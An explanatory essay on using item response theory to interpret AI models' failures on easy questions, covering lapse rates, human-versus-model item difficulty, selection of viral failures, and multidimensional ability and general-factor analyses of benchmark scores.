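The doubter's inference is therefore reasonable if strong models almost never fail simple tasks, or if the hard benchmark has only a few multiple-choice questions. It is weak if strong models sometimes fail simple tasks and their successes on the hard benchmark are genuine.

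### Do strong language models lapse?

The version of the theory without lapses predicts that failures on easy items soon become extremely rare as models get stronger, because each extra unit of ability divides the failure rate by nearly e. With lapses, the failure rate instead levels off at 1 − u.

Kelly and colleagues found that the five best of their 18 models failed 2% to 4% of single attempts on Humanity's First Exam, their test of easy questions. A model that passes items with a difficulty of 7 more often than not must have an ability above 7, at least ten units higher than the difficulty of the easy item. Without lapses, it would miss the easy item less than once in 22,000 tries. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded on the hardest cyber test but misses easy questions far more often than that. Either strong models lapse, or the order of difficulty that people have in mind is wrong for them. An unusually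 flat curve for the easy items could also explain the failures, but then weaker models would fail those items much more often.

Repeating a question helps to separate these explanations. A lapse should cause an occasional failure on almost any easy question. If a model fails the same question repeatedly, as GPT-5.2 did with the car-wash question, that question is hard for it. In DeepMind's test, 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception. Random lapses would be spread more evenly across the questions, so at least part of the 2% to 4% probably comes from questions that are easy for people but hard for models.

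Testers can measure a failure rate better in AI models than in people, because a person remembers a question from the first time. Takayama and Shimizu point out that putting a question to a fixed model in separate sessions gives roughly independent answers. Repeating a question measures that model's failure rate precisely, but estimating the properties of the question itself requires many different test-takers. Item estimates from a few dozen models are therefore imprecise. When Cong and colleagues fitted their statistical model separately to two halves of their data, the AI models' estimated abilities correlated at above 0.99 between halves, and the estimated item difficulties at about 0.79.

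The largest attempt to estimate upper limits for AI cannot rule out a lapse rate of 2%, even though most of its estimates are close to 1. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, fitted the four-parameter model to the answers of 114 AI models on 19,164 benchmark items. The estimated upper limit was above 0.999 for 12,357 of the items. Suppose that 30 of the AI models are so strong that only a lapse could make them miss a certain item. If each has a 2% lapse rate, there is a 55% chance that none of the 30 misses it, and the estimate will then be close to 1.

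Land and Bikel focused on items with very low limits, where strong models keep giving an answer that the benchmark marks as wrong. Usually, the benchmark itself was wrong. Of the 200 items that their method flagged most strongly, 95% had a faulty answer key. According to one key, women in Japan are expected to take the lead in business meetings. So when a model seems to fail an easy question, the error may be in the answer key. However, Land and Bikel used the combined judgement of strong AI models to decide which keys were faulty. If those models all made the same mistake on an easy question, a correct key could be counted as faulty.

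The upper limit is set for each item and is the same for every test-taker, so it can't reflect differences in how often they lapse. *3PL IRT or Rasch?*, an article from the Rasch school of psychometrics, similarly criticises the guessing floor because it corrects everyone's results whether or not they guessed. If stronger models lapse less often than weaker ones, an easy failure counts more heavily against a model. With a lapse rate of 5% for the weaker model in the example and 1% for the stronger, the ratio rises from 1.7 back to 5.4, and the two results nearly cancel again. Results on DeepMind's test suggest such a difference, since the weakest models were far less consistent than the best. Readers may therefore learn a good deal about a model's strength from its rate of easy failures over many questions, even when they learn little from one failure.

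### How school testing met the problem

In *An Upper Asymptote for the Three-Parameter Logistic Item-Response Model*, Barton and Lord (1981) added an upper limit to the model educational testers were using, to allow for able students who slip. They compared the two versions on four data sets. The upper limit improved the fit in only two, and the students' estimated abilities hardly changed. In *The robust estimation of examinee ability based on the four-parameter logistic model*, Jian, Dai and Deng (2021) report that Barton and Lord tried limits of 0.99 and 0.98 on thousands of students and found the changes too small to matter in practice. Research on the upper limit then stalled for about 25 years.

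Later work found that slips do matter in adaptive tests, where a computer chooses each question according to the answers so far. Rulison and Loken (2009), in *I've Fallen and I Can't Get Up*, showed that able students who make mistakes at the start of such a test can end up with scores well below their true ability, even after 45 items. Their estimated ability drops at first but is still climbing when the test ends, which suggests that more questions would have raised it further. Students of low ability who begin with lucky guesses gain much less than the able students lose. The three-parameter model treats the two cases unequally because its guessing floor discounts lucky successes, but nothing in it discounts unlucky failures. Rulison and Loken found that adding the upper limit, along with weaker starting assumptions about the student's ability, reduced the error.

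Both findings can be true. On a fixed test with dozens of questions, one slip is a small part of the evidence. In an adaptive test, a slip also makes the computer switch to easier questions, and correct answers to those do little to raise the ability estimate again. Jian and colleagues report an objection by Green, who argued in 2011 that very able people rarely miss questions of medium difficulty, and that the supposed bias came from picking out the few who did. But rare cases matter to the students concerned, and *A Robust Parameter Estimation Method for Addressing Aberrant Responses* (2026) shows that researchers are still looking for remedies.

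The problem may now carry over to AI. *Leveraging computerized adaptive testing for cost-effective evaluation of large language models* describes an adaptive medical test for language models that begins with a random question and then selects the most informative one at each step. An early lapse could skew the estimate of a model's ability, especially if the test stops after a few items. Similarly, someone trying out a chatbot who gets a silly answer to the first question may never ask the hard questions that would have corrected the impression.

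### Answer patterns that one ability cannot explain

An ability estimate does not show whether the pattern of answers behind it is plausible. Jian and colleagues illustrate this with imaginary test-takers on a ten-item test. One gets the four easiest items right and misses the rest. Another misses the easiest item but gets the next four right. The two-parameter model gives both an ability of −0.755, although the second pattern is much stranger.

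Person-fit statistics measure this strangeness. They flag answer patterns that would be improbable, under the model, for someone of the test-taker's estimated ability. The simplest one counts Guttman errors, which *A Response-Time-Based Latent Response Mixture Model* defines as pairs of items in which the test-taker fails the easier one and passes the harder one. F, the imaginary test-taker who missed 7 + 5 but solved the quadratic equation, has three Guttman errors, one for each harder question F got right. That is the maximum for someone with three right answers out of four. B, who had the same score but missed only the hardest question, has none.

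The count ignores how far apart the items are in difficulty. Other statistics account for this, including lz\*, which compares the probability of the whole response pattern with the probability expected for a person of that ability. *Confidence in mathematics is confounded by responses to reverse-coded items* treats lz\* values below −1.3 as suspicious. It also warns that another common index, U3, becomes unreliable on short tests, so two or three screenshots are unlikely to support a firm conclusion.

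How much we can infer from a student missing an easier item and passing a harder one depends heavily on how far apart the items are in difficulty. *Measuring changes in hydrolysis concept of students taught by inquiry model* reports three chemistry students who missed an item with a difficulty of 0.33 and passed one at 0.46, and describes them as careless. But under the Rasch model, a student who gets exactly one of those two items right will miss the easier one 47% of the time. The students' very high overall scores are better evidence of carelessness than that pair of answers.

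In the running example, the items are ten units apart. If a model gets exactly one of them right, the odds are about 22,000 to 1 that it is the easy one, whatever the model's ability. A model that fails the easy item and passes the hard one therefore fits the Rasch model very poorly. Assuming a lower ability does not improve the fit, so the doubter should first question the assumption of a single ability with these difficulties. Allowing for a 2% lapse rate reduces the odds for the stronger model to about 2,400 to 1. The pattern is still very unusual, mainly because a model with an ability of 3 should seldom pass an item of difficulty 7.

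A flag shows that a pattern of answers is unusual, but not why. *Using Person Fit Statistics to Detect Outliers in Survey Research* lists guessing, cheating and a different approach to the questions as possible reasons on a mathematics test. For a language model, the list would include lapses, leaked answers and tasks whose difficulty differs between people and machines. People's results contain such surprises too. In the American adult literacy data that *3PL IRT or Rasch?* examines, three of the 13 multiple-choice items showed signs of carelessness by able respondents, and two showed signs of guessing.

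### Which failures people get to see

All these calculations assume that the user picked a question, asked it once and saw the result. But most people who hear about a failure on an easy question do so because somebody asked many questions and posted the one ridiculous answer.

The stronger model in the example has an ability of 3 and a lapse rate of 2%. If someone asks it 50 different questions as easy as the one at −3, the probability of at least one failure is about 0.68. For the weaker model, the probability is 0.85. A user's report of at least one failure in 50 questions therefore raises the odds that the model is the weaker one by a factor of only about 1.3.

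If the user instead reports the full count of one failure and 49 successes, the evidence favours the stronger model by about 1.3 to 1, because the weaker one would probably have failed more often. Unreported successes can therefore reverse which model the evidence favours. Without lapses, one failure in 50 would still favour the weaker model, but by 3.4 to 1 instead of 7.3 to 1.

When many people question a model, the mere fact that it sometimes fails is almost no evidence of its ability. If a million people each asked one such question, the stronger model would produce about 22,000 wrong answers and the weaker one about 38,000. Even without lapses, the numbers would be about 2,500 and 18,000. A dozen wrong answers are enough to fill a social media feed, so the feed could look the same in all four cases.

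The most absurd failures are the ones that spread, because an answer that is slightly out of date or a sum that is off by one attracts little attention. A person-fit statistic would not count how absurd a failure is, and absurdity is not evidence of how often the model fails.

Researchers who build tests from failures on easy tasks select those failures in a similar way. Kelly and colleagues collected widely shared posts from X and Reddit, then wrote new questions and kept one only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. Each question also needed what they call "Shock Value", meaning that a failure had to look absurd for a model believed to be so capable. A question that models rarely fail can pass the first filter by chance. If each of the five models had a 2.2% chance of failing a question on any one try, there would be at least one failure in the 20 tries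 36% of the time. According to Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, a competition that accompanies the test offers $50,000 in prizes over three weeks to people who find tasks that the best models still fail.

This is a sensible way to find weaknesses that developers need to know about, but a poor way to estimate how often models fail in ordinary use. The best models' failure rate of 2% to 4% applies to questions that some model had already failed, so their rate on everyday easy questions may well be lower. The effect is smaller for models outside the original five, because nobody chose the questions based on those models' failures.

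A representative sample would supply the missing number, the total number of questions the model answered. A tester could draw 1,000 easy questions at random from those users ask, put each to a fixed configuration, and count every result. With a 2% lapse rate, the stronger model in the example would fail about 22 and the weaker one about 38. A count of 22 would favour the stronger model by roughly 50 to 1, far stronger evidence than any single screenshot could give in either direction. The sample would also show whether the failures are scattered or belong to a few kinds of question, and how many would have caused harm.

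Easy questions are still an inefficient way to measure ability. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (Krumdick, Wiemerslage et al., 2026) uses the standard result that, under the two-parameter model, an item is most informative about a test-taker who has an even chance of passing it. For an AI model with an ability of 3, one item with a difficulty of 3 gives about as much information as 100 items with a difficulty of −3, or about 900 if there is a 2% lapse rate. Testers should therefore measure a model's ability with questions it gets right about half the time, and use a random sample of easy questions to find out how often it fails them.

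## Tasks that are easy for people and hard for models

The difficulty of a test item depends on who takes the test. Testers estimate it from the answers of one group, and another group may find the same item much easier or harder. *Child development with the D-score*, a text on measuring how young children develop, gives the example of climbing stairs. Of two equally developed children, the one who grows up where stairs are rare is more likely to fail because they have had less practice.

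The easy item in the running example has a difficulty of −3 because people find it easy. Suppose its difficulty for AI models is 3. The weaker model (ability 1) would then fail it 88% of the time, and the stronger model (ability 3) would fail it half the time. A failure would favour the weaker model by only 1.8 to 1, instead of 7.3 to 1. Combined with the success on the hard item, the evidence would favour the stronger model by about 4 to 1, even if neither model ever lapses.

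### Comparing groups of equal ability

An item shows differential item functioning (DIF) if it is harder for members of one group than for equally able members of another. A difference in the groups' average results is not enough to show DIF, because one group may be better at the subject. DIF is uniform if the same group has the advantage at every level of ability, and non-uniform if the size or even the direction of the advantage changes with ability.

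A test has measurement invariance if it works the same way in different groups. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give a formal definition, which in the notation of item response theory is:

F(X | θ, g) = F(X | θ)

F is the probability distribution of the answers X, θ is ability and g is the group. The equation means that once you know a test-taker's ability, knowing their group does not help you predict their answers. Without this property, test-takers from different groups who get the same score may not have the same ability.

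Personality tests show how badly invariance can fail for AI. They often include pairs of opposite statements, and a person who agrees with one usually disagrees with the other. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which language models tended to agree with both. The models still got a personality score, but it did not mean what it would for a person.

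To look for DIF, testers compare how test-takers of similar ability from the two groups do on the item. They usually measure ability by the score on the rest of the test. The Mantel–Haenszel method sorts test-takers into bands with similar scores, compares the groups' odds of success within each band, and combines the results. With logistic regression, testers predict success on the item from the score, then check whether adding group membership improves the prediction.

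In *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues applied both methods to students and chatbots. They used answers from 931 students to a 22-question chemistry test and from more than 4,800 people to the 40 quantitative questions of a university entrance exam. Six chatbots, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, took each test 20 times. The regression flagged ten questions on each test, some easier for the chatbots and some harder. Two chemistry experts then examined the flagged chemistry questions.

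| Chemistry question | Students right | Chatbots right | What it requires, according to the experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 92% | 48% | Interpreting simplified pictures of a solution |
| 15 | 78% | 37% | Seeing what "under the same conditions" implies about gas volumes |
| 16 | 43% | 92% | Tracking a concentration through several steps |
| 17 | 48% | 98% | Applying conservation of matter to a whole experiment |

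The students got 71% of the chemistry questions right and the chatbots 76%. But the two groups' success rates on individual questions had a correlation of about −0.07, so a question's difficulty for students was almost no help in predicting its difficulty for chatbots. With only 22 questions, the true correlation could be as high as about 0.35.

To check for false alarms, the researchers replaced the chatbots with random groups of students 50 times. The regression then flagged nothing on the entrance exam and was unreliable for three chemistry questions, only one of which was among the original ten. The Mantel–Haenszel results are harder to trust because they point in the opposite direction for all 20 questions that the regression flagged, even giving the chatbots the advantage on question 6. Such a consistent reversal suggests that somebody swapped the labels, and the raw success rates support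 the regression.

### The problem with matching people and models

Matching students and chatbots by their scores on the rest of the test assumes that the other questions are, on the whole, equally hard for both groups. If nearly half of the chemistry questions have differential item functioning (DIF), a student and a chatbot with the same score may have answered quite different questions correctly.

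More data would not solve the problem. Suppose an average person gets each of five questions right half of the time, while a typical AI model gets three of them right 88% of the time and the other two right 50% of the time. Under the Rasch model, the AI model's ability could be two units higher than the person's, and the last two questions could be two units harder for AI models than for people. Or the two could have the same ability, and the first three questions could be two units easier for AI models. Both accounts predict the same success rates. *Differential Item Functioning* (2026), a review of the methods, works through a similar five-item case and explains that choosing between the accounts requires a further assumption.

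Testers usually assume that most questions, or certain questions called anchor items, are equally hard for both groups. That is often reasonable when comparing two groups of schoolchildren, but nobody knows which questions would qualify when comparing people with models. *DIF Statistical Inference Without Knowing Anchoring Items* warns that results can mislead if the anchors themselves have DIF.

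Comparisons between questions are safer. In the five-question example, the gap in difficulty between the two sets of questions is two units wider for models than for people under both accounts. Testers can therefore show that the order of difficulty differs between people and models. That is enough to undermine the first premise of the doubter's argument, but testers cannot use the same data to show which group is better at chemistry.

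### How closely human and model difficulty agree

In 2024, Zhou and colleagues reported in Nature that language models made errors even on tasks that people rate as easy. Researchers have since measured how closely the difficulty of tasks for people matches their difficulty for models, and most have found a weak to moderate relationship.

*Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) compares models' probability of choosing the right answer with the share of people who got the question right. The two matched most closely on a set of reading questions, where correlations ranged from 0.32 to 0.56 depending on the model. Even a correlation of 0.56 leaves more than two thirds of the variation unexplained. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) reports best correlations of 0.33 and 0.39 on two American medical exams.

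Models are also mediocre at predicting what people will find hard. Brant, Kühn and Pang (2026), in *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs*, had ten models rate 1,031 questions from a Brazilian national exam. The best models ranked the questions moderately well, but they underestimated the difficulty and did much worse on questions with images. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025), GPT-5's ratings correlated with real difficulty at 0.34, compared with 0.44 for the older GPT-4.1. The models' ratings agreed more with one another than with the human results. A model can misjudge how hard students find a question and still answer it correctly, so these ratings are only indirect evidence about where models fail.

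More capable models do not necessarily resemble people more. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) cites a finding that smaller models sometimes match human difficulty better than larger ones, and *Take Out Your Calculators* (2026) reports that models that are weaker at mathematics are often better at imitating struggling students. This may be partly statistical, because a model that gets almost everything right makes too few errors for their pattern to correlate strongly with human difficulty. The mismatch matters beyond school exams, because testers who use human working time to estimate how hard a task is for AI also rely on some agreement between what is hard for people and what is hard for models.

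A question's difficulty for models can change when only its language changes. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, gave about 100 models the same mathematics problems in 11 languages and the same multiple-choice questions in seven. They estimated each question's difficulty and discrimination, or how well it separates strong models from weak ones, separately for each language. On both tests, difficulty estimates had an average correlation of about 0.5 between pairs of languages. The correlation for discrimination was only about 0.1, so a question that separates strong models from weak ones in English may not do so in Swahili.

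Dhar and colleagues then adjusted for some languages being harder for models overall, using the questions with the most stable difficulty ranks as anchors. On average, 48.3% of the mathematics problems and 31.8% of the multiple-choice questions they tested were still significantly harder or easier than in English. For those items, the chance of a right answer shifted by roughly 38 percentage points. Every model tested had fewer than 20 billion weights, and much larger models may be more consistent. But the result is a reason not to treat a question's difficulty for models as a fixed number, even for an arithmetic problem.

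### Counting the letters in a word

Chatbots became notorious for miscounting the r's in "strawberry". *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?* (2025) gives the usual explanation, that models receive text as tokens instead of letters. If the word arrives as "str", "aw" and "berry", the model needs to have learned how many r's each token contains.

Tokens make the task less direct but not impossible. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) points out that a model could in principle store the number of r's in every token and add them up, here 1 + 0 + 2. In *CharBench*, Uzan and Pinter (2025) tested seven models from 2024 and earlier and found that the number of tokens in a word had almost no correlation with success at counting a letter (−0.05 on average). Success correlated more strongly with the length of the word (−0.21) and the true count (−0.31). Tokens seem to cause more trouble when a model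 has to find where a letter first appears in a word, as accuracy on that task fell when the token containing the letter was longer.

Experiments on the internal workings of small models suggest another cause. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read the letter count from a model's internal state. The probes recovered the count from the early and middle layers, but components near the end of the network then lowered the probability of the right answer in favour of a wrong one. Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, found a similar pattern when models counted repeated words. Disabling one late component changed the wrong answer, which shows that the component helped to cause the error but not that the model would have been right without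 it.

There is good evidence of late interference in these small models, the largest of which has nine billion weights. The finding may not apply to the leading models of 2026, which can also avoid the problem by spelling the word out or running a line of code.

### Counting objects in a picture

Newer models still do very badly at some kinds of visual counting. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) contains 17 visual tasks with five problems each, and many tasks involve counting shapes, regions or loops. Three people averaged 96.1%. GPT-5.5, the best of six models, solved 10.6% of the problems, and Claude Fable 5 solved 3.5%. The people solved every problem in the task of counting tangled loops, and the models solved none.

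Researchers disagree about why models miscount objects in pictures. A model that accepts images has an encoder, which turns the picture into numbers, and a language part, which turns those numbers into an answer. *CountVideoBench* (2026) attributes the errors to the encoder, because training on pictures with captions provides almost no information about how many objects there are. *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* (2026) presents evidence against this. The researchers trained a model on pictures with at most 49 objects. A probe could read the right number from the encoder for pictures with up to 120 objects, but the model's answers went wrong once there were more than 49.

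*[De|Re]constructing VLMs' Reasoning in Counting* (Alghisi, Roccabruna and colleagues, 2025) also traced errors to the last step, and improved accuracy by up to 21% by retraining only the output layer. Another proposed explanation is that models mix up the features of separate objects. *Your Vision-Language Model Can't Even Count to 20* (2025) found that counting gets worse when a picture contains several types of object, which would fit this explanation. But when *Visual Structures Helps Visual Reasoning* (2025) added visual structure to help models keep objects apart, GPT-4o's accuracy on natural images rose only from 29.8% to 35.7%.

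The causes may well differ between models and between kinds of picture. The failure itself is much better established than any explanation of it.

### A familiar riddle with one detail changed

In an old riddle, a cowboy arrives in town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday. The answer is that Friday is the name of his horse. If the riddle is changed so that he leaves on Monday, there is no trick, because Monday is three days after Friday.

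In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) wrote 30 such pairs and gave them to nine models and 100 people. The version that was harder for people was easier for the models.

| | Genuine riddles right | Altered riddles right |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |

In about nine in ten of their errors on the altered riddles, the models gave a trick interpretation where a literal one would do. The proposed explanation is that the models memorised the original riddles and their solutions in training. To test this, Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of a riddle and asked it to continue word for word. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original (odds ratio 1.43) and the less likely it was to solve the altered version (odds ratio 0.76).

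For the leading models, this is stronger evidence than exists for either of the counting failures, because the same measurement predicts both the successes and the errors. It is still a correlation, since nobody tested the effect of removing the riddles from the training data. Extended reasoning, which the models did not use, might have helped. *PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) found a similar drop on 149 altered versions of 25 classic puzzles, and reported that prompting models to think in a structured way reduced the errors but did not eliminate them.

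### Explanations that predict new failures

A sceptic can object that "hard for models" only restates the failure. If a question is called easy or hard according to whether the model answers it correctly, no result could count against the explanation. Sühr and colleagues make a similar complaint about claims that language models have human-like personalities, and call for hypotheses that an experiment could refute.

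The objection is fair against any explanation invented after seeing the wrong answer. A useful explanation has to predict which new questions a model will fail. The memory explanation does this for riddles. The simplest version of the token explanation, that splitting text into more tokens makes counting harder, predicts that models will have the most trouble counting the entries in lists of random strings. But in *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026), every model counted those lists more accurately than the comparison lists, by 7 to 24 percentage points, although each entry contained about four times as many tokens.

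If a task is hard for models in general, different models should also fail on the same items. The six models in *An Exam for Active Observers* solved largely different problems, which counts against the idea that all models find the same items hard. Each model solved so few problems that luck may have played a large part in which ones it solved. Even so, testers should try several models before they describe an item as hard for all of them.

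Predictions can be very precise when the training data are fully known. In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, Bhatia (2026) trained a small language model from scratch on a million solutions to the 15-puzzle, in which the player slides numbered tiles into order. Every solution began from a random position. The model solved 99.9% of new random boards but failed on a board that was one move from the solution. Given a board that was already solved, it made several moves and lost.

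The model failed on easy boards because it had seen almost none in training. Random boards are almost always well scrambled, and only about one in three million is within 20 moves of the solution. Anyone who knew how Bhatia had generated the training data could have predicted the failures. Predictions about the leading models will be much rougher, because those models learn from far more varied data, most of it secret, and their training also rewards some skills more than others.

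## Models with several abilities, and single capability scores

An AI model whose training has rewarded some skills more than others needs more than one number to describe it. Multidimensional item response theory gives each test-taker several abilities, and each item draws on them in its own proportions, which psychometricians call loadings. With two abilities, the chance of success is:

P = σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − t)

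Here σ is the logistic curve from the Rasch model, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)). The two abilities are θ₁ and θ₂, the item's loadings on them are a₁ and a₂, and t is the item's threshold, which is higher for harder items. If an item loads on only one ability, the formula reduces to the two-parameter model, with a difficulty of t divided by the loading.

Suppose θ₁ is a model's skill at attacking software and θ₂ is its skill at reading pictures. One task is to write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a security flaw. This task has a loading of 1.2 on θ₁ and 0 on θ₂, and a threshold of 3. Another task is to count the objects in a picture. It has a loading of 0 on θ₁ and 1.5 on θ₂, and a threshold of −1.5. In a new version of the model, θ₁ rises from 1 to 4, but θ₂ rises only from −0.5 to −0.3.

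| Task | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit | σ(1.2 × 1 − 3) = 0.14 | σ(1.2 × 4 − 3) = 0.86 |
| Counting objects | σ(1.5 × (−0.5) + 1.5) = 0.68 | σ(1.5 × (−0.3) + 1.5) = 0.74 |

The new version is far better at exploits, but it still miscounts about one picture in four. The score on a benchmark with equal numbers of both tasks would rise from 41% to 80%, and more than 90% of that rise would come from the exploits. Someone who only uses the model to count things in pictures would hardly notice a difference.

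The counting task is much easier than the other task, with a difficulty of −1 compared with 2.5. If a single ability of 4 governed both tasks, the new version would miscount only about once in 1,800 tries. If the tasks depend on two different abilities, frequent failures on the easy one can be explained without lapses.

A wrong count can still be evidence of how well a model writes exploits, if models that are good at one task tend to be good at the other. Suppose the two abilities have a correlation of 0.7 across models, and a long series of picture tasks has shown that a model is one standard deviation below average at them. The best guess is that it is 0.7 standard deviations below average at attacking software. But if abilities follow a bell curve, about one in six such models would be better than average at it.

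### When one strength cannot make up for a weakness

In the formula above, the abilities add up, so a surplus of one can make up for a lack of the other. Psychometricians call such a model compensatory. For example, a task might require reading a network diagram from a screenshot and then writing an exploit for one of the machines, with loadings of 1.2 and 1.5 and a threshold of 1.5. The old version would succeed 26% of the time and the new one 95%. The formula also implies that a model with enough skill at attacking software would almost always succeed even if it could barely read the diagram, which is hard to believe.

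In a noncompensatory model, every ability that the task needs must suffice. The simplest version multiplies the chances of getting through each part:

P = σ(a₁θ₁ − t₁) × σ(a₂θ₂ − t₂)

If the two parts are as hard as the separate tasks in the table, the chance of success rises from 10% to 64%. Unlimited skill at attacking software could raise it only to 74%, the chance of reading the picture correctly. This ceiling resembles the upper limit u in the four-parameter model, but it depends on the test-taker's ability to read pictures, so it can differ between AI models.

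The right version depends on the task. In a history essay, knowledge can partly make up for clumsy writing. An agent can also sometimes avoid relying on a weak ability. If it can get a text list of machines from the network, it does not need to read the diagram.

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) describes a search game in which the player must find all the tokens hidden in a set of boxes without reopening boxes that cannot contain one. The researchers gave the models a full record of their earlier moves. GPT-5 scored 0.631 out of 1 when it saw the boxes only as a picture, and 0.989 when it also received a text description, although the text added nothing that the picture did not already show. GPT-5 could evidently plan the search, but its weakness with pictures lowered a score meant to measure planning.

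The doubter's claim that hacking requires common sense amounts to a noncompensatory model of hacking, in which an AI model cannot succeed more often than its weakest required ability allows. Testers can check this limit against results. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs on AISI's hardest simulated network. The usual 95% confidence interval puts its true success rate at about 74% or higher, so each ability that the attack needed must have sufficed at least that often. A real company's network might still demand more common sense than the simulated one.

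### How many abilities the test scores support

The formula doesn't specify how many abilities AI models have, so researchers estimate the number from a table of scores with a row for each model and a column for each test. Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of the test scores that captures the most variance, or spread between models. It then finds another sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures the most of the remaining variance, and so on. Factor analysis is similar but allows each test some variation of its own. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, points out that principal component analysis doesn't separate out the quirks of a single benchmark, such as an odd answer format, so they can end up in the estimated abilities.

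Both methods will find some pattern even in random numbers. A common safeguard, parallel analysis, runs the same calculation on random data and keeps only the components of the real data that are larger than chance would produce.

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, found three moderately correlated factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next word) and reasoning. Models given instruction tuning (extra training in following instructions) tended to be better at reasoning but worse at predicting text, so training may improve one ability while weakening another. The researchers acknowledged that their sample was small and the statistical fit poor.

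Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto's *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) found one large component and two small ones. The large one was close to an average of all the benchmarks, and the small ones emphasised mathematics and programming. In a much larger sample, Ilić and Gignac (2024, summarised by Kearns) found a single factor behind every benchmark.

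Two more studies looked for a general factor using different kinds of tests. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) used well-known benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, science and programming to test models released over several years. *AGC-Bench* (2026) tested creativity.

| Study | AI models | Tests | Variance explained by the largest factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 tasks | 33% (all three factors: 82%) |
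| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 7 benchmarks | about 80% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 benchmarks | 66% |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 tasks | 72% of the shared variance |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 benchmarks | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 benchmarks | 90% |
| *AGC-Bench* | 83 | 6 domains | 81.5% |

The percentages are not strictly comparable, because Burnell and colleagues rotated their factors. Rotation divides the variance among factors so that each one matches a group of tasks, which lowers the largest factor's share. The share also depends on the scoring method. In *AGC-Bench*, the general factor explained 85.5% of the variance on tests graded by a language model and 73.6% on tests scored with a formula. Part of the agreement between creativity tests may therefore come from the kinds of answers that language-model graders tend to score highly.

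The assumed relationship between ability and score can matter even more. Kearns found the dominant factor in the table by assuming that scores rise in a straight line with ability. When Kearns converted the scores with a logistic curve and let model size influence the factors, the largest three explained 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor had mostly been a stand-in for size. But converting the scores without including model size gave almost the same result (41%, 37% and 14%), so the change of curve was enough to break up the dominant factor.

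### Evidence for more than one ability

In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Epoch AI, a research group that collects benchmark results, examines the variation in scores that remains after the general component is removed. On benchmarks from 2023 and later, the largest component captured only about half of the variance, and a second was on the border of statistical significance. Models that scored high on the second component did well at operating computers and office work but worse at video, visual physics and very hard mathematics. The five highest were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence "Claudiness", and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

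Epoch AI filled the dataset's many gaps with estimates from the most similar models. This can strengthen patterns that similar models share, so the result needs support from other evidence. Anthropic was known to focus on programming and agents, which does fit the result.

Krakauer reports seemingly stronger evidence of specialisation, but it could largely come from the method. After removing the general component from five benchmarks, Krakauer found that seven of the ten correlations between them were negative and that the average correlation was −0.24. Krakauer interprets this as specialisation that the general factor had hidden. However, the general component was close to a plain average of the five benchmarks, and a model that scores above its own average on one benchmark must score below it on at least one other. With five equally variable tests, subtracting the average is enough to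 produce an average correlation of −0.25.

Scores on competition mathematics still correlated positively with scores on graduate-level science questions (0.59), as did scores on school arithmetic problems with scores on short programming tasks (0.53). These correlations suggest one ability for hard reasoning and another for carrying out routine steps, though 19 models are too few to be confident.

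Krumdick and colleagues use a more practical test by checking whether additional abilities help to predict scores on new tasks. They collected the answers of 65 AI models to 109,564 items from 163 tasks. In their statistical model, every item draws on one general ability and, to varying degrees, on several smaller ones. Given a new AI model's answers to only 16 items, the statistical model predicted that AI model's scores on 112 other tasks with an average error of less than seven percentage points. It did better than a version with only one ability. The main analysis left out reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer, so the results are less informative about the strongest systems of 2026.

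The evidence supports one large general factor and a few smaller ones. Nobody has settled how many smaller ones there are, and the number probably depends on the tests used and on what developers are working on.

### How a general factor can coexist with large gaps

The general factor describes differences between models, so a weakness that all models share does not show up in it. A figure such as 75% or 90% therefore does not mean that models are about equally good at everything. The scores of four imaginary models illustrate this.

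| Model | Coding | Picture tasks |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 10% |
| B | 70% | 15% |
| C | 80% | 20% |
| D | 90% | 25% |

The two columns have a correlation of exactly 1, so a single factor explains all of the variance. Yet every model scores at least 50 percentage points lower on picture tasks than on coding. The gap grows from A to D because coding scores rise twice as much as picture scores.

Tests that nearly every model passes, or nearly every model fails, are left out of the calculation of a general factor. Krakauer notes that once the leading models all approach the maximum score on a benchmark, its scores no longer vary enough to be useful for factor analysis. The data behind a general factor are therefore likely to omit easy tasks, including those that strong models still occasionally fail.

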